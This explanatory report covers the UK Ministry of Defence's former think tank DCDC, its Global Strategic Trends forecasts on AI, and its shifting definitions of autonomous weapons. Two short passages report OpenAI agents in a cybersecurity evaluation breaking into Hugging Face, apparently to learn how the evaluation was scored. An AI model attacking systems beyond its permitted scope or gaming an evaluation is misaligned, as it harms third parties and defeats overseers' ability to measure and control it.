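# The UK's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre: Global Strategic Trends and Military AI

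## What was the DCDC, and what authority do its publications have?

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), as it was called from 2006 to 2024, was the UK Ministry of Defence's think tank. It shared a site at Shrivenham with the Defence Academy. Its staff, a mix of civil servants and officers from all three services, studied how the world might change over the next thirty years, proposed how British forces might fight in that world, and wrote the official guidance on how they operate now. A successor, Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD), has taken over the first two jobs but not the writing of official guidance.

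Whether a DCDC document can fairly be quoted as the British position on military AI depends on the kind of document and, to some extent, on who signed it. Although the Ministry of Defence's name is on the cover, in some documents the ministry says within the first few pages that the contents do not represent its views.

### From Shrivenham to the Military Strategic Headquarters

The UK Ministry of Defence's 1998 *Strategic Defence Review* promised a "Joint Defence Centre" to give all three services a single, clearer long-term view of how the forces and their methods would develop. Its particular responsibility would be doctrine, with peace support operations a main interest. The paragraph announcing it does not mention forecasting the state of the world. By May 1999 the planned centre was called the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre, and George Robertson, then Defence Secretary, told MPs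 that it was taking shape at Shrivenham (Hansard, 1999).

The name DCDC dates from April 2006. Powerbase's wiki entry *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre* quotes the ministry's 2008 explanation that the centre had expanded to become "the Defence authority for doctrinal, conceptual and futures work" and had taken on extra staff to reflect the needs of the individual services. A two-star officer (a major general or the naval or air force equivalent) ran the centre.

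Two reorganisations followed, which some accounts conflate. On 1 July 2024 Strategic Command, the headquarters above DCDC, launched an Integration Design Authority, and DCDC became Defence Futures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page gives that date and notes a further restructuring after Defence Reform, an overhaul of the whole department. The reform took effect on 31 March 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The New Operating Model*. It gave the Chief of the Defence Staff command of the service chiefs for the first time and put him in charge of a new Military Strategic Headquarters. In a ministerial statement of 1 April, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government called this headquarters "the single point of force design and delivery".

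F&FD is part of that headquarters, so it cannot date from July 2024, the date sometimes given. The ministry was using the new name on its website by November 2025.

Not every team moved with it. The Joint Doctrine Team now has its own page, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine*. Defence Futures also had a legal team that reviewed new weapons and maintained the services' manual on the law of armed conflict, but it is unclear where that team went, because the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page doesn't list it. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions still requires Britain to review new weapons, so someone in the ministry presumably does so.

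The people who write the forecasts and concepts now work on the staff of the officer who commands the force they help to design. They are closer to decisions than the in-house think tank at Shrivenham was, but their forecasts are still not policy.

### Foresight, concepts and doctrine

In the McGuinness Institute's *Learning from the UK Defence Force think tank*, a visitor from New Zealand who spent time with the centre in 2023 described how it divided its work. The futures team looked thirty or more years ahead, the concepts team covered the medium term, and the doctrine team dealt with the present. Each team had its own lead and passed its findings to the next.

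Foresight is the study of several plausible futures to test plans, rather than predicting one. The centre's main work of this kind is Global Strategic Trends (GST), a series of long-range studies now in its seventh edition. The narrower Future Operating Environment papers describe the conditions in which British forces may have to fight. Neither series is government policy. In its summary of the seventh edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the ministry warns that the findings "do not represent the official policy of the UK government" or its own. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) includes a similar statement that it is not "official policy or strategy".

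The disclaimer is not new, but its basis has changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015) said that it did not give the government's official position because DCDC was "the MOD's independent think tank". The 2026 paper came from an Assistant Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Vice-Marshal Mark Ridgway, inside the Military Strategic Headquarters. It is hard to call that source independent, and the 2026 disclaimer does not claim that it is.

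A concept is a proposal for how the armed forces might fight or operate in future. Joint Concept Notes (JCNs) have no disclaimer in their opening pages. Instead, each is "promulgated as directed by the Chiefs of Staff", the most senior officers of the armed forces. This gives a JCN some authority, because it means the military leadership wants planners to work from it, but it does not mean that ministers have adopted or funded its proposals. The UK Ministry of Defence described its concept writers as looking "beyond current policy and financial horizons", so a concept can hardly be read as a statement of that policy.

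Some concept notes also carry more authority than others, and their signatories are a better guide to this than the formula. The heads of the Navy, Army and Air Force, the Commander of Joint Forces Command and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff all signed the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Force Concept* (2017), or JCN 1/17. They called it the "principal Defence-level guidance" for all future force development. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), or JCN 1/18, carries the same formula, but its foreword is by the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser and the director of DCDC, who hoped "to inform and guide" policy and strategy. The formula was used even more loosely in September 2025, when it appeared above the title of the Director Integrated Warfare Centre on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025). The web page for that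 note lists the director as the publishing authority and omits the Chiefs of Staff.

Doctrine is official guidance on how the armed forces operate now. It is the most authoritative of the three, though not every doctrine publication is endorsed. The UK Ministry of Defence describes Joint Doctrine Publications (JDPs) as "fully endorsed UK national doctrine". Joint Doctrine Notes (JDNs) look similar, but the ministry says they are not endorsed. It issues them to start a debate, set out an initial position or spread good practice. A definition that would be the ministry's settled guidance to its commanders in a JDP is therefore only a suggestion in a JDN.

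Doctrine is also the least home-grown of the three, because the ministry adopts NATO doctrine where it can and writes a national version only where it has to. The New Zealand visitor's picture of ideas flowing from futures to concepts to doctrine is therefore incomplete, since much of what British commanders read has to suit the other allies as well. Doctrine also draws on officers' experience. In a letter to an RAF journal, Major General Newton, then head of DCDC, invited officers to send in what had worked for them in the field. He would not promise to put "every nugget" into the next JDP, but he guaranteed that somebody would read what they sent.

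### How one document was meant to lead to the next

A chart in the *Future Force Concept* shows the intended order, from the near term to the long term. Concepts of operations for the existing force come first, at about five years ahead, followed by Joint Force 2025, the force the government had already set aside money for. The *Future Force Concept* covers roughly ten to twenty years ahead. The Future Operating Environment work looks beyond that, and GST looks furthest, at thirty years. The documents offer less detail as they look further ahead.

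The 2018 note on human-machine teaming, the practice of dividing military tasks between people and machines, shows how this worked. In its preface, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the note "subordinate to" the *Future Force Concept*, whose findings it expands, and places it in the context of two foresight documents, the fifth edition of GST and *Future Operating Environment 2035*. In the 2017 *Future Force Concept*, the service chiefs listed AI and the growth of remote and automated systems among the likely sources of military change, and asked how Britain could generate "future mass effect", meaning weight of numbers. In response, the 2018 note suggests that robots could add mass without a matching number of soldiers.

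The note also defined some terms. Remote and automated systems (RAS) is DCDC's collective term for uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels and the software that runs them. Narrow AI is AI built for specific tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do everything a human brain can do, and do it as well.

DCDC specified when readers should stop relying on the note, which few official documents do. The note covers the period to 2035, but only for as long as AI remains narrow. DCDC warns in the preface that when or if AGI comes near, the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid".

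The Ministry of Defence withdrew the *Future Force Concept (JCN 1/17)* (2017) on 15 December 2023 as no longer current, according to the publication's page. In September 2025 the ministry still listed the subordinate note, alongside the seventh edition of GST, among the documents underpinning its work on command and control. A concept note can therefore stay in use after the framework it was written to fill out has been withdrawn. DCDC partly acknowledged this problem in its front matter, where it asked anyone wishing to quote a publication to check first that it "remains authoritative".

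The foresight part of the chain has held up better. For *Future Operating Environments 2040*, the UK Ministry of Defence looked for features that recur across the five scenarios in the seventh edition of GST. It labels features that appear in every scenario "good bets" for force designers, and those that appear in many "probable bets". A third group covers unlikely events with severe consequences, for which planners should either prepare or knowingly accept the risk.

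The horizons have shortened, however. The 2017 and 2018 notes looked ahead to 2035, but the 2025 note on command and control stops at about 2030, on the grounds that anything later is "highly speculative" given the pace of technology.

### How the centre makes Global Strategic Trends

The GST programme dates from 2001, when the ministry produced a paper called *Future Strategic Context of Defence*. That paper and the white papers after it led to the first edition two years later. The seven editions are:

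- First edition, 2003
- Second edition, between 2003 and 2007
- Third edition, 2007, covering 2007 to 2036
- Fourth edition, 2010, *Out to 2040*
- Fifth edition, 2014, *Out to 2045*
- Sixth edition, 2018, *The Future Starts Today*
- Seventh edition, 2024, *Out to 2055*

The seventh edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends (GST 7) starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". The Futures Team divided the world into nine regions and five shared spaces, including outer space and cyberspace, and assigned each topic to a group. The groups collected data, ran workshops and wrote more than 60 research papers. They then compared the regional findings to see which trends held worldwide, using society, the economy and the environment as their main headings. Part of the literature review used AI. The team also had permission to try large language models,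 and always cross-checked their results.

The team says those it consulted included 47 academic institutions and over 10,000 individuals. It visited 40 countries, some of them virtually. Officers and civilians from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden worked on the team.

From this, the team identified six "drivers of change", with 22 trends beneath them. The drivers are competition between powers, demographic pressure, climate change, technology and connectivity, economic and energy transition, and inequality and the strain it puts on governance. The team plotted each trend by its likely impact on global security and by how uncertain it seemed, and mapped which trends affect which others. Finally, it wrote five scenarios for the world order. In one, shared dangers force states into a new multilateral settlement, and in another the present system survives. In the third, China leads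 a Eurasian bloc. In the fourth, a devastating regional war is followed by deglobalisation. In the fifth, companies, cities and criminal networks take the place of failing states.

The breadth of consultation is a strength, and planners can test their plans against the scenarios. The trends are weaker as forecasts. The Ministry of Defence itself describes the scores for impact and uncertainty as subjective, and most of the trends are worded with a direction but no rate or date: there will be more migrants, the world's population will be older, and societies will depend more on automation and AI. Such statements are difficult to get wrong, but also difficult for planners to act on. On its *Global Strategic Trends* page, the ministry nonetheless promised that the edition would provide "an important body of evidence" for the defence review the government had just announced.

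DCDC also bought research from the Global Strategic Partnership, a consortium that the research institute RAND Europe formed for this purpose with the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the University of Exeter. The consortium could also call on others, including the defence company QinetiQ and the military historian Sir Hew Strachan, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Research partnership visits Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC)* (2018). In a tender notice of November 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) offered £2 million for four years of research support from April 2022. The ministry tied the work to failings found by three official inquiries: Chilcot's into the Iraq war, Levene's into the running of the ministry, and Haddon-Cave's into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft.

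An official concept can draw on a paper commissioned from outside. DCDC asked the partnership for four exploratory papers on command and control (C2), the people, processes and technology that commanders use to direct forces. RAND's *Command and Control in the Future* dates them to 2023 and 2024. The second paper dealt with the "C2 enterprise", meaning all the organisations, including civilian ones, that might be involved in an operation. In September 2025 the phrase appeared in the ministry's own concept note, with a footnote citing RAND.

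## What did its forecasts say about AI, and how have they fared?

DCDC saw early that AI would matter, and in 2018 it gave the subject more weight than some well-regarded outside experts did. Its more specific claims have done less well. Some of what it expected by 2055 had already happened by late 2026, and other claims were too vague to prove wrong. The ministry tests its ideas about future war against five scenarios, none of which mentions AI.

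DCDC stopped collecting evidence for the third edition of GST, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Trends* (2007), in December 2006, although it called the report a "live document" and promised regular updates online. For the fifth edition, the ministry excluded events after 30 April 2014. Such a cut-off does little harm to a forecast about ageing populations, but a forecast about AI can be out of date within two years.

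### The 2018 edition

The sixth edition came out on 15 October 2018, according to the government blog post *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow?* (2018). Its central idea was that the rate of change "may outpace good governance and unity". In it, the UK Ministry of Defence identified 16 "focus areas" with high potential to change humanity profoundly. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" is first on the list, and automation at work, technological change and human enhancement are separate entries. The numbering is probably not a ranking, because the team plotted each area separately by impact and uncertainty.

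Four months earlier, Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018) had been less convinced of AI's importance. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*, a report for the research institute Chatham House, they called the AI of the day "somewhat mundane" and thought it very likely to stay that way for the foreseeable future. They considered services such as Google Translate useful, but saw no prospect yet of such services noticeably changing the balance of power between states. They wrote that a truly non-human intelligence probably would change it, but that the more extreme ideas about AI were a long way from reality.

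DCDC has been closer to right than the Chatham House authors in this disagreement. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. But it is fairly easy to be right by naming AI as one of 16 things that might change the world. The two sides were also not far apart. Jacob Parakilas, one of the Chatham House authors, later wrote a research paper on the United States for the seventh edition.

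### Augmenting people

The UK Ministry of Defence had promised to follow the sixth edition with studies of selected implications, some written with partners abroad. One of these was *Human Augmentation: The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), which DCDC produced with the planning office of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It proposes that planners think of a person as a platform, like a ship or an aircraft, whose performance they can measure and improve. The methods it covers include exoskeletons, drugs, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces.

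DCDC and its German partners linked AI to human augmentation because a faster machine leaves its human partner as the slower of the two, and they saw augmentation as the way to keep people and machines working together. They also argued that armed forces could not wait for society to settle the ethics, since rivals might not wait. They suggested that there may be a moral obligation to augment people where it would protect them, and that national interest could end up deciding the matter.

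The appeal to rivals is too broad, because it would justify almost anything an adversary might be willing to do. The obligation to protect is a better argument, but it raises the problem of consent. A soldier may not feel free to refuse an implant that a commanding officer describes as voluntary, and will still have it after leaving the army. Thinking of a person as a platform does not help with this problem, because refitting a platform such as a ship does not require its consent.

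DCDC continued to cover augmentation in the seventh edition of GST, in which the UK Ministry of Defence expects it to become more common, including for military purposes, while safety and ethics "remain a concern".

### What the 2024 edition expects of AI

AI turns up all over the seventh edition, in passages on cyberattacks, factories, hospitals and propaganda, but the section devoted to it takes up only about four of nearly 450 pages. The trend towards societies that depend on AI has neither a rate nor a date, but elsewhere the UK Ministry of Defence is more specific:

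| Expected development | By when | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as many devices that run AI on board, without needing a cloud connection | 2030 | "could" |
| AI surpasses humans on image-based tasks | 2030 | "likely" |
| Language software helps to break down barriers between societies | 2055 | "may" |
| AI, automation and autonomy feature more in military operations | 2055 | "likely" |
| AI writes its own code or develops itself | "In the longer term" | "not an implausible development" |
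| Rapid automation causes large-scale unemployment in some sectors | No date | "may" |
| Deepfakes become indistinguishable from reality | No date | "could" |

The military forecast rests partly on the expectation that populations in much of the developed world will stop growing or shrink. Some governments may therefore need machines to make up for a shortage of recruits, while others will simply want the military advantage. As evidence of this trend, the ministry cited the American and Chinese research budgets for 2023, which included money for drones, human-machine teaming and AI to support commanders. It expected states to differ in how far they adopted these technologies, depending on what machines cost compared with people, how many casualties their societies would accept, and their legal and ethical scruples. Because equipment takes so long to develop and buy, it expected most change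 to be gradual unless a major war sped it up.

That exception was already under way. The same chapter has a photograph of reconnaissance drones built in Cyprus for Ukraine, and the caption describes rapid mass production as "a defining feature of the war". A planner seems to gain little from learning that such machines are likely to be more common in 31 years' time.

The ministry's discussion of AI's dangers concentrated on what people might do with it, such as deliberately feeding it biased data, manipulating voters or consumers, or making deepfakes. The ministry also worried that regulators would fall behind, and that software might one day interpret a person's thoughts before that person was conscious of them. It cited an example of bias from the pandemic, in which hospital software rated patients as more seriously ill if they were lying down for their chest X-rays, because the severe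 cases in its training data had come from people too ill to stand.

For each of its five scenarios for a new world order, the ministry lists "watchpoints", events that would suggest the world is heading that way. Several concern technology in general, but none mentions AI by name. States agree on how to regulate technology in the cooperative scenario, China takes the lead in setting standards in the scenario it dominates, and a network of companies takes over regulation in the one where states fail. A planner can therefore use the scenarios to ask what Britain should do if the dollar loses its dominance or NATO gains members, but not if one country's AI pulls well ahead of everyone else's or AI progress stalls.

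### From one operating environment to several

*Future Operating Environment 2035*, published in 2015, built on the findings of the fifth edition of GST. DCDC had not yet begun to include alternative worlds in the series, and the paper's title referred to a single environment. Its replacement, published in March 2026, is called *Future Operating Environments 2040*. The UK Ministry of Defence chose the plural deliberately, arguing that any single view would be too simple for a world so changeable and contradictory.

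AI appears in all three of the new paper's groups of bets. The good bets, which hold in every scenario, include predictions that AI will become a core part of military decision-making and that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. They also include predictions that weapons will become more autonomous and that AI will make it harder to hide by combining data from many sensors. One probable bet is that AI and bioengineering together will "overcome human limitations", the theme of the 2021 augmentation study.

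The high-impact, low-probability group includes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In this scenario, it "replaces artificial general intelligence and is differentially adopted", so that some have it and others do not. The group also includes war in space and the prospect that states will respect established international law and agree norms for new technology.

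In the chapter on disruptive capabilities, the ministry calls the step from AGI to superintelligence "feasible by 2040", though something feasible can still be unlikely. It is a little odd that AGI itself is not in any of the groups, since the forecast for superintelligence assumes that AGI will already exist. In its 2018 note on human-machine teaming, DCDC had said that its assumptions would fail if AGI came near. Eight years later, the ministry treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, without saying how likely AGI is or when it expects it.

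Military commands now usually aim to keep a human "in the loop", approving each action, or at least "on the loop", watching and able to step in. If AI verifiably outperforms people, the ministry expects a further move to a human who only starts the loop, and in some circumstances to no human at all. It also expects decisions that now take minutes to take seconds, and units that have lost contact with headquarters to rely on AI to carry on alone. Two armies might each use AI to deceive the other's AI. Commanders would then struggle to tell whether a person, a machine or both had made an enemy decision, and might escalate by mistake.

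The ministry's method for choosing bets also has a weakness. It defines the first two groups by how often a feature recurs across the five scenarios, and the third by how likely the feature is. Recurrence is a sensible test if the scenarios differ in ways that matter to the feature being tested. These scenarios differ in who holds power and how well states cooperate, but they don't cover AI. AI may come out as a good bet in all five only because the experts who did the analysis assumed it from the start.

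### How the claims look in late 2026

The worst miss concerns AI that writes code. In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence said only that self-coding AI was "not an implausible development" in "the longer term", and its main example was a revolution in computer games. The ministry had some hint of faster change, since a footnote two pages earlier cites a 2021 magazine article called *AI is learning how to create itself*. Two years after the study, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. People still supervise that work, so this is not quite AI developing itself, but two years is much sooner than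 "the longer term" suggests in a study that runs to 2055.

Its forecast about language was already out of date when it was published. The ministry thought that software might be helping to break down language barriers by 2055, but in 2018 Cummings and colleagues had used Google Translate as their example of a useful but unexciting service.

The claim about images has a date and a probability word, but it can't be scored because the ministry never said which tasks it meant. The footnote doesn't clarify this, since it cites a news story about a language model, GPT-3, matching college students at reasoning. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without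 it. This shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, which is a different claim from the ministry's.

On jobs, the ministry was right about disruption, but mass unemployment has not arrived. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank saw AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Yet *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026. The forecast was that automation "may" cause large-scale unemployment in "some sectors" at some point before 2055, so neither figure can refute it.

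DCDC's 2018 worry about governance has held up well, at least in the United States. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

One forecast came true much sooner than its horizon suggested. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* warned that "civilian AI agents" might create effects that commanders could not tell apart from preparations for an attack. Four months later, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation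 was scored. No government or armed force was involved, but a victim would have had trouble knowing that at the time.

The ministry deserves credit for the warning, but it said less about the cause. In its 2026 paper, it makes trust in AI depend on how well the system withstands enemy attacks such as poisoned data, manipulation and sabotage, but no enemy caused what the agents at OpenAI did.

It is too soon to judge the forecast that superintelligence is unlikely, though the evidence since March has not made it look more likely to be right. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees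 on any task. Given this evidence, a planner could reasonably leave superintelligence in the low-probability group, but ignoring it altogether would break the ministry's own rule for low-probability outcomes.

### Is it fair to score foresight at all?

One complaint about GST is that it treats the future as a continuation of the past. A workshop report by NATO (2018) describes DCDC's principal method as identifying "robust trends" and projecting them forward. In the sixth edition, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged feedback that a trends-based approach "can give too linear a view of the future" and added alternative worlds in response.

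One projection in the seventh edition of Global Strategic Trends does not match the trend it is based on. The UK Ministry of Defence puts the world's output of data at two zettabytes in 2010 and an estimated 181 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). "Going by this trend", it continues, the figure could pass 32,500 a year by 2055. But growth from two to 181 in 15 years is about 35% a year, and another 30 years at that rate would give roughly 1.5 million zettabytes. The ministry's figure requires growth of only about 19% a year. Slower growth may well be the better guess, but the ministry does not explain the change.

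Its probability words are even harder to interpret. In the sixth edition, as in the fifth, the ministry declined to give probabilities, on the grounds that figures would be "simplistic, and probably misleading". That is defensible, but the words it used instead have no fixed meaning. Neither the introduction nor the glossary of the seventh edition explains what probability "likely" represents, or whether "could" is weaker than "may". Without those definitions, nobody can tell whether DCDC's forecasters were overconfident or too timid, so the forecasters can't correct for it. The executive summary describes the state of the world when earlier editions appeared, but doesn't check their forecasts. It also calls the 2010 edition the third, when it was the fourth.

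DCDC replies that it never set out to predict the future. In the sixth edition of Global Strategic Trends, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it aimed to stop planners from assuming a future that suited their existing plans, and to get them thinking about "possibility not probability". On that view, a scenario that never happens may still have been useful if it exposed a bad plan.

This is a good defence of scenarios but a poor one of a sentence stating that AI will probably surpass people at something by 2030, which is a prediction whatever the introduction calls it. Such sentences can also influence government. The sixth edition quotes a House of Commons briefing paper by Lunn and Scarnell (2015), *The 2015 UK National Security Strategy*, which described GST as "one of the main contributions" to the process behind that year's strategy.

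The defence of scenarios as a way to test plans has a further problem with AI, because they can test a plan only against things that vary from one scenario to the next. A force designer who wants to know whether a plan would survive a rival getting superintelligence first will find no scenario about it in the seventh edition, and only one line about it among the bets of 2026.

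## When did the DCDC count a weapon as autonomous?

The DCDC counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand what its commander wanted and work out for itself how to achieve it. No weapon could do that in 2011, when the centre set out the definition in a note on drones, or in 2017, when it repeated the definition in full doctrine. The Ministry of Defence could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still keep everything it owned or was building. Two House of Lords committees objected. The ministry has since dropped the definition and declined to adopt another.

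### The 2011 definition

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDN 2/11, 2011), DCDC defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose between several courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, though a human may still be watching. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. An automated system, by contrast, responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

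In its commentary, DCDC set an even stricter standard, writing that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. A machine remains automated, however complex its rules, as long as someone can show that it follows them and lacks that level of understanding. DCDC concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous, even if its manufacturer described it that way.

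The two definitions leave a gap that matters more now than it did in 2011. A neural network trained to recognise tanks fits neither definition, because nobody can predict its output by reading its rules and it cannot understand its commander's intent.

DCDC did not apply the distinction consistently. The note's legal section describes C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as fully automated. Eight pages later, the ethics section gives C-RAM as an example of an autonomous weapon. DCDC also thought "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably already achievable where targets were easy to tell apart, and pointed to data from two existing missiles, Brimstone and ALARM.

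DCDC called a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, without asking a human, "only a small technical step" from one that finds targets and reports them. It thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law of armed conflict. Making that assessment would be difficult in practice, because distinguishing civilians from combatants and judging whether the expected harm is proportionate both take sophisticated judgement. DCDC thought this would probably require AI, which most estimates put five to fifteen years away. Meanwhile, the ministry had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon's chain of command.

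### Would drones make war too easy to choose?

The note raised the concern that leaders might go to war sooner if drones meant they no longer had to risk their own side's lives. It cited American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where capable manned aircraft were available but went unused, and said force on that scale would have been unlikely without drones. But it also said that every commander has a duty to reduce loss of life, and that nobody objects to bomb disposal robots.

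The DCDC also worried about legitimacy, because insurgents can portray an enemy who kills from an air-conditioned cabin as a cowardly bully. But the operator in that cabin is under less stress than a fighter pilot and can watch a target for hours, which should lead to better decisions.

The paper again argued both sides on machines that decide for themselves. It said that to a robot, a school bus and a tank are both just algorithms, and that it cannot imagine the consequences of hitting either. But it also said that a robot cannot hate, and so would not commit a massacre like My Lai out of anger. The paper called for a clear British policy on acceptable machine behaviour, and asked whether it was already too late and the world had embarked on an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality".

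DCDC held that responsibility lies with the last person to issue the command authorising an action. This rule depends on the machine behaving predictably afterwards, and DCDC admitted that predictability falls as missions grow more complex. The rule therefore works least well for autonomous machines, since DCDC's own definition said their individual actions might be unpredictable. To address this, DCDC required supervision throughout long and complex missions, with a two-way data link to the aircraft. It left open whether a programmer whose error led to an unlawful killing would be guilty of a war crime.

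Six years later, DCDC treated much of this as settled. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017), it set out to "debunk" the mythology surrounding drones and said there was no evidence that they had lowered the threshold for going to war. In the same paragraph, it welcomed the possibility that drones would allow humanitarian missions once considered too risky, which would also lower the threshold for using force, even if for a good cause.

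### The pledge

JDP 0-30.2 repeated the 2011 definitions almost word for word, but it was endorsed doctrine, while the 2011 paper had been meant for debate. In it, DCDC wrote that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". DCDC also pledged that British weapons would always be under human control, as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight, authority and accountability.

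The DCDC acknowledged that its definitions were tied to British policy on autonomous weapons and to Britain's interpretation of international law, and that other countries often used the same words differently. It also said that fully autonomous weapons, as it defined them, did not exist and were unlikely in the near future. It doubted that commanders or politicians would want to hand over their decisions to such weapons even if they did exist.

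The first promise was therefore easy to keep, but it may not always be. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose their own course of action without depending on human oversight. That is much of what DCDC required of an autonomous weapon, though the agents fall well short of self-awareness.

### One munition, two definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an operator marks out a search area, sets a time limit and loads the thermal profile of one type of air defence vehicle. After launch, the munition finds a matching vehicle and strikes it without further human input.

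Under DCDC's definition, this weapon is automated. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile, and does not take into account why its commander wants air defences destroyed or whether jamming them would do just as well. DCDC would have classed it as a missile rather than an unmanned aircraft, because the 2017 doctrine excludes from that category anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to be recovered.

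The usual definition abroad is much simpler. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in slightly different words, both count a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The munition can do this, so it is autonomous under this definition.

A British government could buy thousands of these munitions without breaking its pledge if it used DCDC's definition, but buying even one would break the pledge under the American definition. The commitment to human control might not prevent the purchase either. DCDC said that weapons may operate in automatic modes as long as a person sets "appropriate parameters", and the operator who marked out the search area has arguably done that. If states agreed to ban autonomous weapons, whether the ban covered this munition would depend on the definition they chose.

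### What the centre's lawyers did

Military lawyers on DCDC's staff judged whether a new weapon was lawful, through the reviews that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires. They would have reviewed the munition under either definition.

According to the 2017 doctrine, the reviews covered weapons and the ways of using them, including data links and the software that processes target data. The lawyers assessed each system against treaties and customary law, and consulted Red Cross commentary, academic work and Britain's reservations. They did a full review of foreign equipment even when the selling state had already done one. For a remotely piloted aircraft, they needed to know exactly what information the crew could see and how long the aircraft took to respond to a command. A review could begin early enough to influence a weapon's design.

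A single legal review before a weapon enters service is less useful if the weapon's AI keeps learning, because it may later behave in ways the lawyers did not assess. In 2023, the second Lords committee asked the government to set thresholds for reviewing such a weapon again. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence accepted that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. The response did not specify how much change counts as material, or who would detect changes the weapon made to itself.

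### Three meanings of autonomy

By May 2018, DCDC was less sure that it could distinguish autonomy from automation. In Annex A of DCDC's note on human-machine teaming, the UK Ministry of Defence says there is no "clear, definable and universally agreed boundary" between the two, and distinguishes three uses of the word "autonomy".

In the technical sense, a system is autonomous if it can do its task without continuous human control. It need not be sophisticated, and even a landmine can sometimes qualify. In the ethical or legal sense, autonomy means agency and the ability to make independent decisions. DCDC suggests that arguably only sentient beings can be called autonomous in this sense, and says that no machine will be while AI remains narrow. In the relative sense, autonomy is a matter of degree and can differ from one function to another. For example, a drone might navigate by itself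 but need permission to fire.

DCDC considered the relative sense often the most useful, because it lets commanders adjust how much they leave to the machine according to the risk. It also suits the loitering munition best, since it focuses on who chooses the target. But a pledge not to build autonomous weapons needs a threshold for what counts as autonomous, and a sliding scale does not provide one. The annex nonetheless repeats the pledge, adding that systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, are "very highly automated". The glossary a few pages later still has the old definition.

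In the note's main text, DCDC warned that laws written before a technology is possible, or even understandable, may be unworkable or open to misuse by others. Its example was a Nevada law that, by DCDC's account, defined autonomous vehicles as those in which AI replaced human decision-making. Modern cars do this whenever their anti-lock brakes or crash avoidance systems activate, so the law accidentally heavily restricted vehicle sales, and the state quickly repealed it.

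Nevada's mistake is a better argument against careless definitions than against early laws, since the state found it and corrected it. A treaty would be harder to correct, which supports DCDC's case, but waiting also has a risk, because states may buy the weapons in the meantime and then have a reason to defend them. DCDC's own definition had the opposite fault to Nevada's, since it covered nothing.

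### The Lords object twice

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence found Britain's definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's and wanted it changed within eight months, according to *Lords AI committee*, by the campaign group Article 36. The committee warned that without an agreed definition, Britain could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", Army Technology reported.

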